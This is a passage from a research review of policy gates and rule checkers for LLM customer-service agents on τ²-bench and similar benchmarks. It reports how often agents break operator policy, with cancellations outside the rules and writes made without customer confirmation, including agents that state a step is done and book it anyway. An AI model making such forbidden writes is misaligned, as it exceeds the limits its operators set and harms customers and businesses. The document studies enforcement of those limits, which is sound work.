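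The last column multiplies each gain by that group's share of the 50 tasks. For GPT-4o mini:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

Of the 31 additional successful runs, 25 were in tasks with a refusal. The gates refused no calls in the other 24 tasks, so the six extra successes there must be due to chance variation between runs. Conversations between two models vary from run to run even at temperature 0. The interval for those 24 tasks runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 14.2.

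The tasks with refusals were also harder for the agent without gates. GPT-4o mini had solved them 13.8% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the other tasks, which is consistent with forbidden writes causing many of the failures. Forbidden writes were not the only cause, since the agent still failed two thirds of the runs in that group with the gates in place.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 153 of 250 runs (61.2%) without gates and 179 (71.6%) with them. The gates refused calls in 43 runs, compared with 83 for GPT-4o mini. The total gain was nearly equal for the two models despite this difference, perhaps because the stronger model is better at finishing a task after a refusal. The evidence for GPT-5.2's gain is weaker. The interval for the 10.4-point gain starts at 0.4, nobody repeated the experiment with new seeds, and Reddy and colleagues call the result suggestive. They had also chosen the gates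 using GPT-4o mini. On three tasks where the gates refused calls, GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates than without them.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In the same GPT-4o mini runs, the gain was 30.0 points on eight airline tasks that the researchers had picked because they provoke forbidden writes. A company that tests a gate on its worst incidents will see a similarly exaggerated gain.

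### How often the gates were right

To find out whether the refusals were justified, Reddy and colleagues compared each refused call with the task's reference solution. If the solution contained the same write, they counted the refusal as wrong. Their audit pools several sets of runs and includes a fifth gate, for changes to basic economy tickets, which was not among the four in the main experiment. They also removed one gate at a time from the set of five to see how success changed:

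| Gate | Refusals | Wrong refusals | Precision | Change in success without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

A gate's precision is the share of its refusals that were correct. The cancellation gate had 100% precision and made half of all refusals. It was also the only gate whose removal lowered success, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement attributed to the four gates.

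The baggage gate used in the main experiment was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals, so it mostly blocked legitimate changes. A gate that miscalculates the free allowance will make the same mistake every time, and the agent cannot make the correct baggage change. A wrong refusal by the read-before-writing gate does less harm, because the agent can look up the record and repeat the call.

The last column is harder to interpret because removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, even though all nine of its refusals were correct. A gate that refuses so few calls is unlikely to have such a large effect, and the study reports no intervals for these figures, so most of the increase could be noise.

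The 100% precision shows only that none of the 161 refused cancellations was in a reference solution. Refusing a cancellation that was permitted but that the task didn't call for would also count as correct. Princeton University found forbidden cancellations in the reference solutions to some of the original tasks, and such errors make correct refusals count as wrong. The study used corrected tasks, which reduces this problem.

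The audit also weakens the evidence from the GPT-5.2 count. Reddy and colleagues take the refusals in 43 of the model's runs as direct evidence that it still attempts forbidden writes. It probably does, but one of the four gates was the baggage gate, so some of those runs may contain only wrong refusals.

### Tools that already check

If gates help in the airline domain because its tools accept forbidden calls, they should add little in the retail domain, where the tools enforce the rules themselves. On eight retail tasks, adding gates for the shop's rules changed success from 40 of 64 runs (62.5%) to 37 (57.8%), a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Reddy and colleagues trace most of the drop to a bug in their gates, which refused corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. When both the gates and the tools check the same rule, a mistake in either can block a valid write.

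The retail result fits the explanation, but a modest gain could easily go unnoticed in only eight tasks. The result also covers only rules that the retail tools enforce. They don't check order ownership, so a gate for it would not duplicate an existing check.

The other control used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls in which bad calls generally return errors. The added gate checked only whether the called function existed. It never refused a call in 200 multi-turn tasks, so the difference in success, 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it, reflects chance variation. Because the gate tested no policy rule, this control provides little evidence about policy gates, and retail is a much better test of them.

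The researchers looked for a second domain where gates should help and found none. A suitable benchmark needs structured tool calls, tools that accept forbidden calls, rules that code can check against the records, scoring based on the final state, and tasks that tempt the agent to break the rules. WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, came closest once the researchers had written a policy for it. Of the five gates they tried, only one refused a call, and the error it caught was an omission. Few users in WorkBench push for something forbidden.

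### A false booking date and an endless loop

In airline task 48, the customer pushes to cancel a booking by saying it was made that morning, which would put it within the 24-hour limit. According to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, an undated page by a maker of policy-enforcement software, the reservation record gives a creation date 13 days earlier. The agent should refuse and change nothing.

The agents that Reddy and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, passed this task at most once in 16 runs without the gates and in all 16 runs with them. The cancellation gate takes the date from the reservation and doesn't use the conversation, so a false story has no effect on it.

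A model can catch this lie by itself, because the true date is in the reservation record, which the agent can read. SASY reports that Claude Opus 4.5 passed the same task in five of five runs with only the policy in its prompt. The company sells enforcement, so it had no reason to make the unprotected agent look good. Five runs with a different simulated customer do not allow an exact comparison, but they do show that a model can succeed without enforcement. The researchers therefore go too far when they argue that better prompting could not help in such a case, on the grounds that the model knows the rule and is misled about the facts.

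GPT-4o mini failed all five runs of task 39 for a different reason. The gates refused one call after another, and the model didn't find a permitted alternative. The gates worked as intended and prevented the forbidden write, but the customer's request remained unresolved.

### Refusal or information

A gate stops the write and tells the agent which rule the call would have broken. Either effect could explain the improvement in the airline runs. Reddy and colleagues did not compare detailed refusals with refusals that gave no reason. They also did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt or asking the model to review its plan before acting. They developed and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so part of the gain may be specific to those tasks.

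Another team has since run a similar experiment, with different models and an additional comparison. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had a language model turn the airline policy into 16 rules that code can check. They then tested four versions of the airline domain with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as both the agent and the customer. Each version had 100 runs, two for each of the 50 tasks:

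| What happens around a forbidden write | Success | Forbidden writes executed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 26 |
| Tool results include facts and rule verdicts computed from the database; writes run unchecked | 52% | 4 |
| The first call returns a warning; an identical second call goes through | 49% | 8 |
| The gate refuses | 54% | 0 |

The gate raised success by 15 points (interval 4 to 26), close to the gain for GPT-4o mini. Showing the agent what the rules implied for the record raised it by 13 points. The differences among the three versions with rules are well within the margin of error, so most of the gain may come from the information. Only the gate stopped every write that its rules forbade.

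This comparison does not show whether repeating the rules in the prompt would work as well, because the software in the second version did more than remind the agent of the rules. It also worked out facts, such as the age of the booking, that the agent would otherwise have had to look up and calculate. All four versions had the full policy in the prompt, and the agent without checks still executed 26 forbidden writes.

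The new experiment doesn't remove the other limits either. It uses the same 50 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted two of their rules after comparing them with reference solutions. They also didn't find a second domain where a gate should help. In the retail conversations published with the benchmark, no model repeated a once-only operation on the same order, because the tools reject such calls. In telecom, Qwen3-235B made unwanted writes in 54% of 114 runs, but the policy allowed all of them, so a gate that checks whether a write is permitted would not have blocked them. Most often the agent had switched on data roaming for a customer who hadn't asked for it.

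Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model from the same family, went from 73.0% to 75.5% over 200 runs per version, a difference well within chance. It made wrong writes in 57 of the 200 ungated runs, but only 7 of the 200 contained a write that the rules could catch, compared with 24 of 100 for Qwen3-235B. Most of the smaller model's errors were wrong flights, payment methods or passenger details in calls that the policy otherwise allowed.

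## How often agents attempt forbidden writes

Published rates of rule-breaking by language agents range from under 1% to 87%, and much of that range comes from what each study counts. Suppose an agent proposes three writes in one conversation with Mara. It cancels order B20 after she says yes. It corrects the address in her profile without asking her to confirm. Then, with her agreement, it tries to cancel A17, which has already arrived, and the tool refuses. This single conversation supports five different rates:

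| Unit | Rate |
|---|---|
| Conversations with at least one invalid write | 1 of 1 |
| Proposed writes that break a rule | 2 of 3 |
| Executed writes that break a rule | 1 of 2 |
| Proposed writes that break a rule about the stored records | 1 of 3 |
| Executed writes that break such a rule | 0 of 2 |

The last two rows leave out the address change because the database doesn't record whether Mara agreed to it. A checker needs the conversation to determine that, and somebody has to decide what counts as agreement.

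*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the difference between attempts and effects by running the same tests in two environments, one that blocks prohibited calls and one that lets them through. In one category of stress test, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited calls at a rate of 82%. In another example from the paper, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 when the limit was $1,000 per transaction, but an agent with tools made two transfers of $1,000. A check on the size of each transfer would allow both, so the choice of rules matters too.

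Other studies count whole tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated business software, reports how many attempts at a task broke none of its prohibitions, and *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) does something similar for office work. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, count both calls and conversations on τ²-bench, using code for one measure and a language model as judge for another. The main results look like this, along with three from the airline experiments with gates:

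| Study | Model | Benchmark | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | gemma-4-26B | τ²-bench airline | Proposed writes that break a coded rule | 234 of 353 (66.3%) |
| Yu and colleagues | gemma-4-26B | τ²-bench retail | Proposed writes that break a coded rule | 188 of 611 (30.8%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | τ²-bench airline | Proposed writes that break a coded rule | 359 of 413 (86.9%) |
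| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | τ²-bench airline | Runs with a write that breaks a coded rule | 24 of 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | τ²-bench airline | Runs with a write that breaks a coded rule | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | τ²-bench airline | Runs with a call refused by one of four gates | 43 of 250 (17.2%) |
| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | τ²-bench, three domains | Runs in which a forbidden call changed a record | 28 of 1,390 (2.0%) |
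| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | τ²-bench, three domains | Runs flagged by a model judge | 131 of 1,346 (9.7%) |
| *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* | Llama 3.1 | Its own stress tests, one category | Attempts at prohibited calls | 82% (N = 100) |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Sixteen model runs | Its tasks with prohibitions | Task attempts that broke a prohibition | 232 of 2,640 (8.8%) |
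| *Unfinished-Bench* | GLM 5.3 | Its own office tasks | Tasks with a violation, rule in an internal document | 0.5 to 1.0% of 194 |

The 66.3% and the 2.0% come from the same benchmark, and they look irreconcilable until one examines how the two teams measured them.

### Replaying an unguarded agent's writes

Yu and colleagues ran gemma-4-26B on τ²-bench with no gate, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks and four times on each of the 114 retail tasks. The same model played the customer. They then replayed the 706 conversations through a checker with 16 hand-written rules for airline tasks and 11 for retail. The checker tested only calls to write tools, comparing each against the transcript up to that point. Writes that the tool itself rejected still counted, so the result is a rate of proposed writes.

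The team also built a gate, using a language model to extract its rules from the policy. Measuring violations with the hand-written set instead of the gate's rules avoids circularity, since a gate always appears perfect when judged by its own rules.

The undefended agent broke at least one coded rule in 234 of 353 airline writes (66.3%) and 188 of 611 retail writes (30.8%), or 0.94 violations per airline run and 0.41 per retail run. The lower retail rate can't be attributed simply to the retail tools' own rule checks, because the count includes calls those tools rejected. The reported 95% intervals (61 to 71% for airline and 27 to 35% for retail) assume that calls are independent, but repeated runs of the same task tend to produce the same mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger.

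Llama-3.3-70B did worse, with violations in 359 of 413 airline writes. In the undefended runs, gemma-4-26B solved 39.2% of airline attempts and Llama-3.3-70B solved 22.8%, while the best models of late 2026 solve more than three quarters. The violation rates therefore describe weak agents, of the kind a company might run on its own computers to keep customer data in-house.

### One yes for several writes

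Both policies tell the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit yes before it changes the database. The checker accepts each yes for only one write. If a user says yes once to cancelling two reservations, the first cancellation passes and the second counts as a violation.

Yu and colleagues also calculated the rates assuming that one yes covers every write the agent has announced. The airline rate falls to 36.8% (about 130 calls) and the retail rate to 13.6% (about 83 calls). So 44% of the airline violations and 56% of the retail ones depend on how one sentence in the policy is read.

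The lower figures are more useful for judging how often agents do something the business would want stopped, since a customer who agrees to two cancellations and gets both has little to complain about. Even these figures are high, at more than one in three airline writes. The team considers the strict reading closer to the policy's wording, and it may be.

Missing confirmation was also the most common reason for a refusal when the researchers turned on their gate. It accounted for 61% of the 226 refused airline calls and 84% of the 208 refused retail calls. Another 23% of the airline refusals were for cancellations that met none of the policy's conditions. The gate enforced the strict reading, and each time an agent repeated a refused call, it counted as another refusal.

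Final-state scoring misses most of these violations. Of the 239 retail runs that the benchmark passed, 52 contained a violation if each write needs its own yes, and about 24, or one in ten, did if one yes can cover several writes. On the airline tasks, the corresponding counts were 17 and about 9 of 98 passing runs.

### An audit of the checker

A rate of 66% is high enough to raise the suspicion that the checker is wrong. Yu and colleagues sampled 160 writes from runs with and without the gate. In each domain, the checker had flagged 30 of the sampled writes as violations and passed the other 50. They gave these writes, along with the conversation up to each call, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge. They provided the full policy in one pass and only the coded clauses in another, and withheld the checker's rules and verdicts in both.

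The two agreed on 50.0% of calls with the full policy and 51.6% with the coded clauses. A standard way to correct for luck is the statistic κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was −0.01 and 0.02, so the judge's verdicts agreed with the checker's about as often as chance would predict.

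The researchers then went through the 77 disagreements on the coded clauses. Where a disagreement turned on a fact, such as a booking time or a baggage allowance, they worked it out again from the recorded tool results:

| Cause of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge got a recorded fact wrong | 30 |
| The judge let one yes cover several writes | 24 |
| The judge required a proper list of details before the yes | 19 |
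| The checker missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The judge's factual errors were often basic. It marked four bookings as too old for the 24-hour cancellation window when they were 23 hours old. It flagged seven cabin changes because nobody had verified that the flights were still upcoming, although all of them were. It also approved six incorrect baggage charges.

The checker's three misses were all in retail. One was a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. The other two were exchanges of an item for the identical item, which the exchange tool doesn't catch either. Two new rules for these cases raised the retail rate from 27.7% to the published 30.8%.

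The researchers found another error when they examined the gate's refusals. The checker treats every change to a basic economy reservation as forbidden, but the policy allows a change of cabin. Claude Opus 4.5 used this allowance to get around a faulty answer key. Ten of the 234 airline violations are cabin changes that broke no other coded rule. Without them, the rate is 63.5%.

The checker probably also passed some forbidden writes. Given the full policy, the judge flagged 14 writes that the checker had passed, citing rules that had not been coded into the checker, such as one on recomputing a price. Some of those objections may be wrong, given the judge's record of factual errors.

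The near-zero κ is less damaging than it looks, because the checker did well on matters of fact and 43 of the 77 disagreements were about what the confirmation sentence requires. The researchers settled the disputes themselves and work for a company that keeps its gate's code private, but they have released the case-by-case sheets.

### Calls stopped by a guard

Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. Their guard has 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom domains, and it inspects every tool call, including lookups, before the call runs. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks, once without the guard and twice with it. In one guarded version, the guard reported to the agent only that a call had not run. In the other, it also reported which rule had failed.

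In the 2,780 guarded runs, the guard stopped 1,702 calls:

| Category | Calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation failure | 572 | A write the customer has not confirmed |
| Invalid invocation | 551 | A tool that does not belong to the agent |
| Temporal incompatibility | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer |
| Policy prohibition | 313 | A cancellation that meets none of the conditions |
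| State incompatibility | 157 | A return of an order that has not arrived |

A further 72 stops were technical faults in the guard's connection to the benchmark. The numbers add up to 2,076 because a call that fails in several ways is counted more than once. The authorisation failures also overlap. They include 338 writes without confirmation and 268 calls on something the customer does not own. Together these make 606, which is 34 more than the total number of authorisation failures, so at least 34 calls were both.

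Not all of the 1,702 stopped calls were distinct forbidden writes. Nearly all the invalid invocations came from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's phone with tools that only the customer has. Another 164 calls were stopped solely because of two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy. Many calls were also repeats, so the 1,702 calls represent 1,146 distinct actions. The smallest model made 809 of the stopped calls, almost half.

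The breakdown by rule is more useful for tool design. In 1,140 guarded retail runs, the guard blocked 18 calls for breaking the rule on order ownership, which the retail tools do not check. That is few, but the simulated customers seldom ask for other people's orders, so the agent has little opportunity to make this mistake.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often τ-bench's retail tools return a precondition error. The guard's log is a substitute, because the guard caught such calls just before they reached the tool. It stopped 36 attempts to return or exchange undelivered orders and 11 attempts to change orders that were no longer pending. Together that is about 4 per 100 retail runs, compared with 13 per 100 for missing confirmation. These agents broke the order-status rule, which the tools enforce, much less often than the confirmation rule, which the tools leave to the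 agents.

The agents may have been more careful about status than about confirmation because the status is a single word in the order record, while confirmation has to be obtained from the customer at the right moment. The data can't support the idea that in-tool errors taught them this care, since the guard stopped the calls before the tool could return an error, and an agent starts each run without any memory of earlier ones.

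### From 66% of writes to 2% of runs

Without the guard, the Qwen agents executed at least 33 calls that broke a rule and changed a record. Sankar and colleagues found them by replaying the 1,390 unguarded runs through the guard's rules, leaving out the two rules that are stricter than the policy. Seventeen calls came too early, 14 did not fit the state of the record and 3 were prohibited outright, with one call counted in two of these groups. The calls occurred in 28 runs, 18 of which came from the two smallest models.

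This count is a lower bound. The replay could not check whether the customer had confirmed a write, so the count omits missing confirmation, the most common fault in the gemma-4-26B transcripts. It also omits forbidden calls that had no effect. For example, 36 calls in the unguarded runs did not fit the state of the record, but only 14 of them changed anything. The tools probably rejected many of the other 22.

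The two percentages also have different denominators. The 66.3% is a share of airline writes, while the 2.0% is a share of all runs, including telecom runs and runs where the agent had no reason to write anything.

A fairer comparison uses the calls that each team's gate refused, since both gates checked confirmation during the conversation. Dividing by the number of gated runs in each domain gives:

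| Refused calls per 100 gated runs | gemma-4-26B | Five Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, missing confirmation | 55 | 36 |
| Airline, forbidden cancellation | 20 | 14 |
| Retail, missing confirmation | 38 | 13 |

The gap is now a factor of 1.4 to 3. The match is rough, because the two gates detect confirmations differently and both count repeated attempts. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to the models, because the Qwen agents solved 69% of the airline tasks without a guard, far more than gemma-4-26B.

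One discrepancy remains in the Qwen results. The guard stopped 313 prohibited calls in the guarded runs, but the replay found only 40 in half as many unguarded runs, and only 3 of those changed a record. Retries after a refusal inflate the guarded count but probably don't explain the whole difference, so the figure of 33 may be too low for prohibited writes as well as for unconfirmed ones.

The 9.7% rate comes from a model judge that read the unguarded conversations. The judge could consider confirmation and other rules that the code does not cover, which is one reason its rate is higher. But the judge was Qwen3.8-27B, which also played the customer and was one of the five agents. It flagged 163 guarded runs as well, about 6%, even though the guard had approved every executed call in them. In 18 cases, it flagged the agent for switching on roaming for a customer whose line was recorded as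 abroad. A good part of the 9.7% could therefore be the judge's mistakes, and a rate from such a judge is hard to use without an audit like the one for the airline checker.

### Rules that come with the tools

The τ-bench policies are long documents, so an agent might overlook a sentence. Other benchmarks attach conditions to individual tools, which is more favourable to the agent. The largest of these is *SOPBench*, which has 167 tools in seven customer-service domains and more than 900 tests.

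*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version with 663 tests in five domains. The agent works in an environment with permissive tools and reads the conditions in ordinary language. A second copy of the environment has the same conditions written as code and records a violation whenever the agent makes a call whose conditions are not met.

For example, to book a driving test, a customer must be at least 16, be eligible for the test and have asked for a valid time slot. The test generator makes each condition true or false in turn and builds a matching customer request and database. The agent should carry out some of these requests and refuse others, and the correct answer for each is known.

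A run passes only if the agent breaks no condition, leaves the database in the correct state and looks up what it needs before acting. An agent that guesses correctly without checking also fails, so the failures include runs in which the agent broke no condition. GPT-4o passed 69.1% of the tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.2% and GPT-4o mini 43.7%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, reached 91.5%, but only on the healthcare tests. The most common error was a missing or misplaced check, followed by a wrong decision about whether the action was allowed.

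Most models did better when they received only the tools and conditions relevant to the request, so part of their difficulty was finding the right rule among many. Models did much worse when a second model, playing the customer, kept pressing them to go ahead. On the healthcare tests, this pressure cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 51.2% to 25.6% and GPT-4o's from 81.7% to 53.0%.

Those models date from 2024. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, tested newer models on the benchmark's banking tasks. Given the official text of the rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4% of 125 tasks and Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6%. Rewriting the same conditions as short programs, with instructions for checking each one, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate to 86.4% but did not change Qwen3.7-Plus's.

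The agent has to refuse in 86 of these banking tasks. *Compile, Then Page* reports that the benchmark's best published score on them is 90.7%, which leaves eight failures. Eight is roughly the maximum number of forbidden writes in those tasks, since an agent can also fail by refusing without making the required checks.

A rule can be placed even closer to the call, in the description of the argument it governs. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, Skripko (2025) put format rules there, such as a fixed number of commas or a particular closing phrase, and tested models on 750 requests. No model got more than 80% right. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, followed the word-count rule 82% of the time and the letter-frequency rule 36% of the time.

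The score is a poor guide to how well models respect preconditions. Skripko removed the rules that models found easy and the functions for which they got every request right, so the remaining cases are harder than average. A system message also required the models to call a function in every case, because Anthropic's newer models kept stopping to ask the user about the format. In a shop, stopping to ask is often correct. Counting letters is also a different skill from noticing that an order has not been delivered. The test does show that placing a rule right next to an argument does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

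Reminders can help with simple formats. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) describes models that wrote "Paris" where the tool's documentation called for a city and a country, and reports far fewer such errors when the models were prompted to copy the documented format. More reasoning has mixed effects. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under many constraints, GPT-5.1 was better at staying within the call limits for particular tools when its thinking mode was on, but worse at staying within the limit on total calls. *CCTU* attributes this to longer deliberation, which it says improves planning but also leads to more exploratory calls.

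### The strongest models

No one appears to have published a rate of forbidden writes per proposed write for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The available figures for newer models are in coarser units.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* has the broadest coverage, with sixteen model runs on 165 tasks that prohibit some action, some argument or some change to a protected record. Agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of the 2,640 attempts. Most failures on these tasks came from agents not completing required work. The compliance figure is therefore limited as a measure, because an agent that does nothing also counts as compliant.

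*Unfinished-Bench* reports much lower rates for GLM 5.3. When the rule was in an internal document, the model broke it in one of 194 tasks (0.5%), and in two (1.0%) when the set-up pushed the agent to persist. When the user stated the rule, the model never broke it, with or without that push. The difference is far too small to show that where a rule is stated matters for this model.

The count for GPT-5.2 in the table includes an unknown share of wrong refusals. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.2% on OpenRouter's airline tasks. A forbidden write that changes the database nearly always makes a run fail, so at most about a fifth of the model's runs contained one. The true share is probably well below that, since runs also fail because of wrong flights, omitted steps and badly formatted numbers. This limit does not apply to writes made without confirmation.

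Uncertainty about how often agents attempt forbidden writes affects how people build checks. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses a language model to turn a customer-service policy into questions for a reviewer of each proposed write. It then discards questions that raise an alarm too often, on the grounds that "real violations are rare". This is a sensible way to remove bad questions if violations are rare, as with GLM 5.3. With an agent like gemma-4-26B, which often fails to ask for confirmation, the same filter might discard the question about confirmation.

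## Losing track of the record as a cause of invalid writes

An agent can look up Mara's reservation, get a record showing an economy ticket without insurance, and cancel the reservation ten messages later, although the policy forbids this. The agent may have read the right facts but no longer used them when it made the write. In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) built an agent with a separate store of looked-up records to prevent this failure.

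The order in which information reaches the model makes the explanation plausible. The model reads the policy before it knows which booking it will deal with. The rule about insurance becomes relevant only when a lookup returns an uninsured economy ticket, and many more messages and lookups soon follow that result. If the agent then changes the booking, the transcript contains both the old version and the new one. Before each write, the model has to find the latest version of the record and the rules that apply to it, then combine the two.

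An agent can also make the same invalid write because it never looked up the booking, not because it lost track of what it found. *τ*-bench's scoring cannot separate these cases, since both leave the database in the same wrong state. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) distinguishes failing to acquire state from failing to maintain it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a test of agents with long-term memory, found failures of the second kind. The correct latest value was in the text retrieved for the agent in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

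### Showing, instructing and enforcing

If agents fail because the current state is hard to find, displaying it should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simulated purchasing project of 10 or 15 steps, such as selecting a vendor and placing the main order. Some steps have prerequisites. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes some prerequisites.

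Each request has a new work order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with that number and the step's code. This line counts as a booking, the equivalent of a write, and its precondition is that the step is still open and its prerequisites are complete. Every episode contains traps, including two requests for steps that aren't ready and two new requests for steps already finished. One wrong or missing booking fails the whole episode.

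The rules, the model and the episodes stayed the same while the researchers changed how the state of the project reached the agent:

- **Transcript:** the agent has only the project plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** software adds the exact status of every step to each user message.
- **Instruction:** software works out which step the user means and adds one line about it, such as an order not to redo a finished step.
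- **Gate:** the agent gets the same instruction, and software also refuses bookings that break the rules.

Each success rate below comes from 128 episodes. "Reasoning" means that the model writes out its thinking before each reply.

| Version | Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
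| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Instruction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Gate | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

When Qwen3-235B ran without reasoning, the checklist raised its success on the 10-step project from 0.38 to 0.55. Telling the agent what the state meant for the current request produced the larger gain, to 0.84. On the 15-step project, the checklist's gain could have been due to chance. In a version about releasing software, the checklist scored 0.44 and the transcript 0.48, a difference that could also have been due to chance.

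The gate's score of 0.98 is weak evidence about the model, because a trivial program that books every request would score 0.99 behind the same gate. The score mainly shows that the gate's own record of the project was nearly always right.

The scoring also makes the checklist look worse than it was. If an agent declined a request but quoted the new work order number, its refusal was counted as a booking. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting such refusals, the four rates on the 10-step project became 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. By this count, displaying the state removed most repeats of finished steps, which fell from 64 in 128 episodes with the transcript to 7 with the checklist.

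A refusal in words cannot trigger a write when the agent acts through real tool calls. The researchers rebuilt the project with real tool calls and ran 50 episodes per version. The rates for Qwen3-235B were 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98. The gate did not refuse any calls in its 50 episodes, so the instruction alone must account for nearly all of the last two rates.

### Repeating a step marked as done

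In one 10-step episode, the user asks for the insurance certificate for a delivery at turn 15, and the agent books the step under work order #W1941. At turn 20, the user asks the agent to sort out the delivery insurance and gives a new number, #W7375. Under the plan, the agent should confirm that the step is done and book nothing unless the user explicitly orders a redo.

Qwen3-235B booked the certificate again when it had only the transcript. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and booked it again. With the instruction, it referred the user to #W1941 and booked nothing. It also behaved correctly in the gate version, so the gate never had to refuse a call. Later in the episode, the user reports a problem with the certificate and orders a redo. The agent should then book it a second time, so a simple ban on repeating steps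 would have blocked the correct action.

In the checklist version, the agent had not lost the fact. It stated the fact and acted against it. To see how typical this was, Zhang and colleagues went back to 248 requests for finished steps in the transcript version and asked Qwen3-235B for new replies, changing one thing at a time. They did the same with 100 requests in the version with tool calls:

| Change | Repeats the step, text | Repeats the step, tool calls |
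|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 9% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% | 2% |
| Checklist added to the system prompt | 21% | 9% |
| Instruction not to redo the step, in the user's message | 1% | 0% |
| Agent's earlier booking reworded as ordinary prose | 36% | 8% |
| Agent's earlier booking reply deleted | 79% | 13% |

The checklist halved the error in text, but only when it was placed next to the request. Rewording the earlier booking made the error more common, although the information was still there. The model apparently relied on its own booking line to recognise finished work and made little use of other statements of the same fact.

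When the researchers took the model's most probable reply to each unchanged request, 52 of the 248 replies repeated the step. In 42 of these, the model never mentioned that the step was done. It named the step, confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and made the booking, but skipped the other precondition, that the step had not already been done. This is a different failure from searching for a fact and getting it wrong.

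Qwen3.6-35B failed differently. In 58 of its 103 repeated bookings, it wrote that the step was done and that it would book nothing, then added the booking line anyway. With tool calls, it repeated only 2% of finished steps, so the format caused most of its errors in the text version.

The researchers also had Qwen3-235B keep its own list of finished steps. It scored 0.70 on the 10-step project with this list and 0.55 with the accurate checklist. When refusals that quote a number don't count as bookings, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.79. In 24 of 26 repeated bookings, the agent's own list already showed the step as done.

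### Reasoning before each action

On the 10-step project, reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's success with the transcript alone from 0.38 to 0.80 and reduced repeated bookings from 70 to 17. With reasoning, the instruction and the gate no longer differed by more than chance. The comparison isn't exact, because the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B are separately trained models.

Reasoning did not help the model when an earlier version of the plan omitted the sentence saying that each step is performed only once. The model scored 0.27 without reasoning and 0.29 with it. It treated a new request for a finished step as a new order, which is a reasonable reading of such a plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded with reasoning in 16 of 32 episodes when the sentence was missing and in all 32 when it was included. Some apparent failures to keep track of state therefore occur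 because the plan doesn't state the rule.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it switches reasoning on and off within the same model. The agent moves log files into an archive and must leave locked files alone. At the start, it sees which files are locked. Background events later change some of the locks, and the agent is told which file changed but not whether it is now locked. It has to work that out from the history, which stays in the prompt in full.

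Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning before each command, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4 to 4.8% with it. Deleting the earlier reasoning after each turn made little difference as long as the model reasoned again before the next command. But in episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

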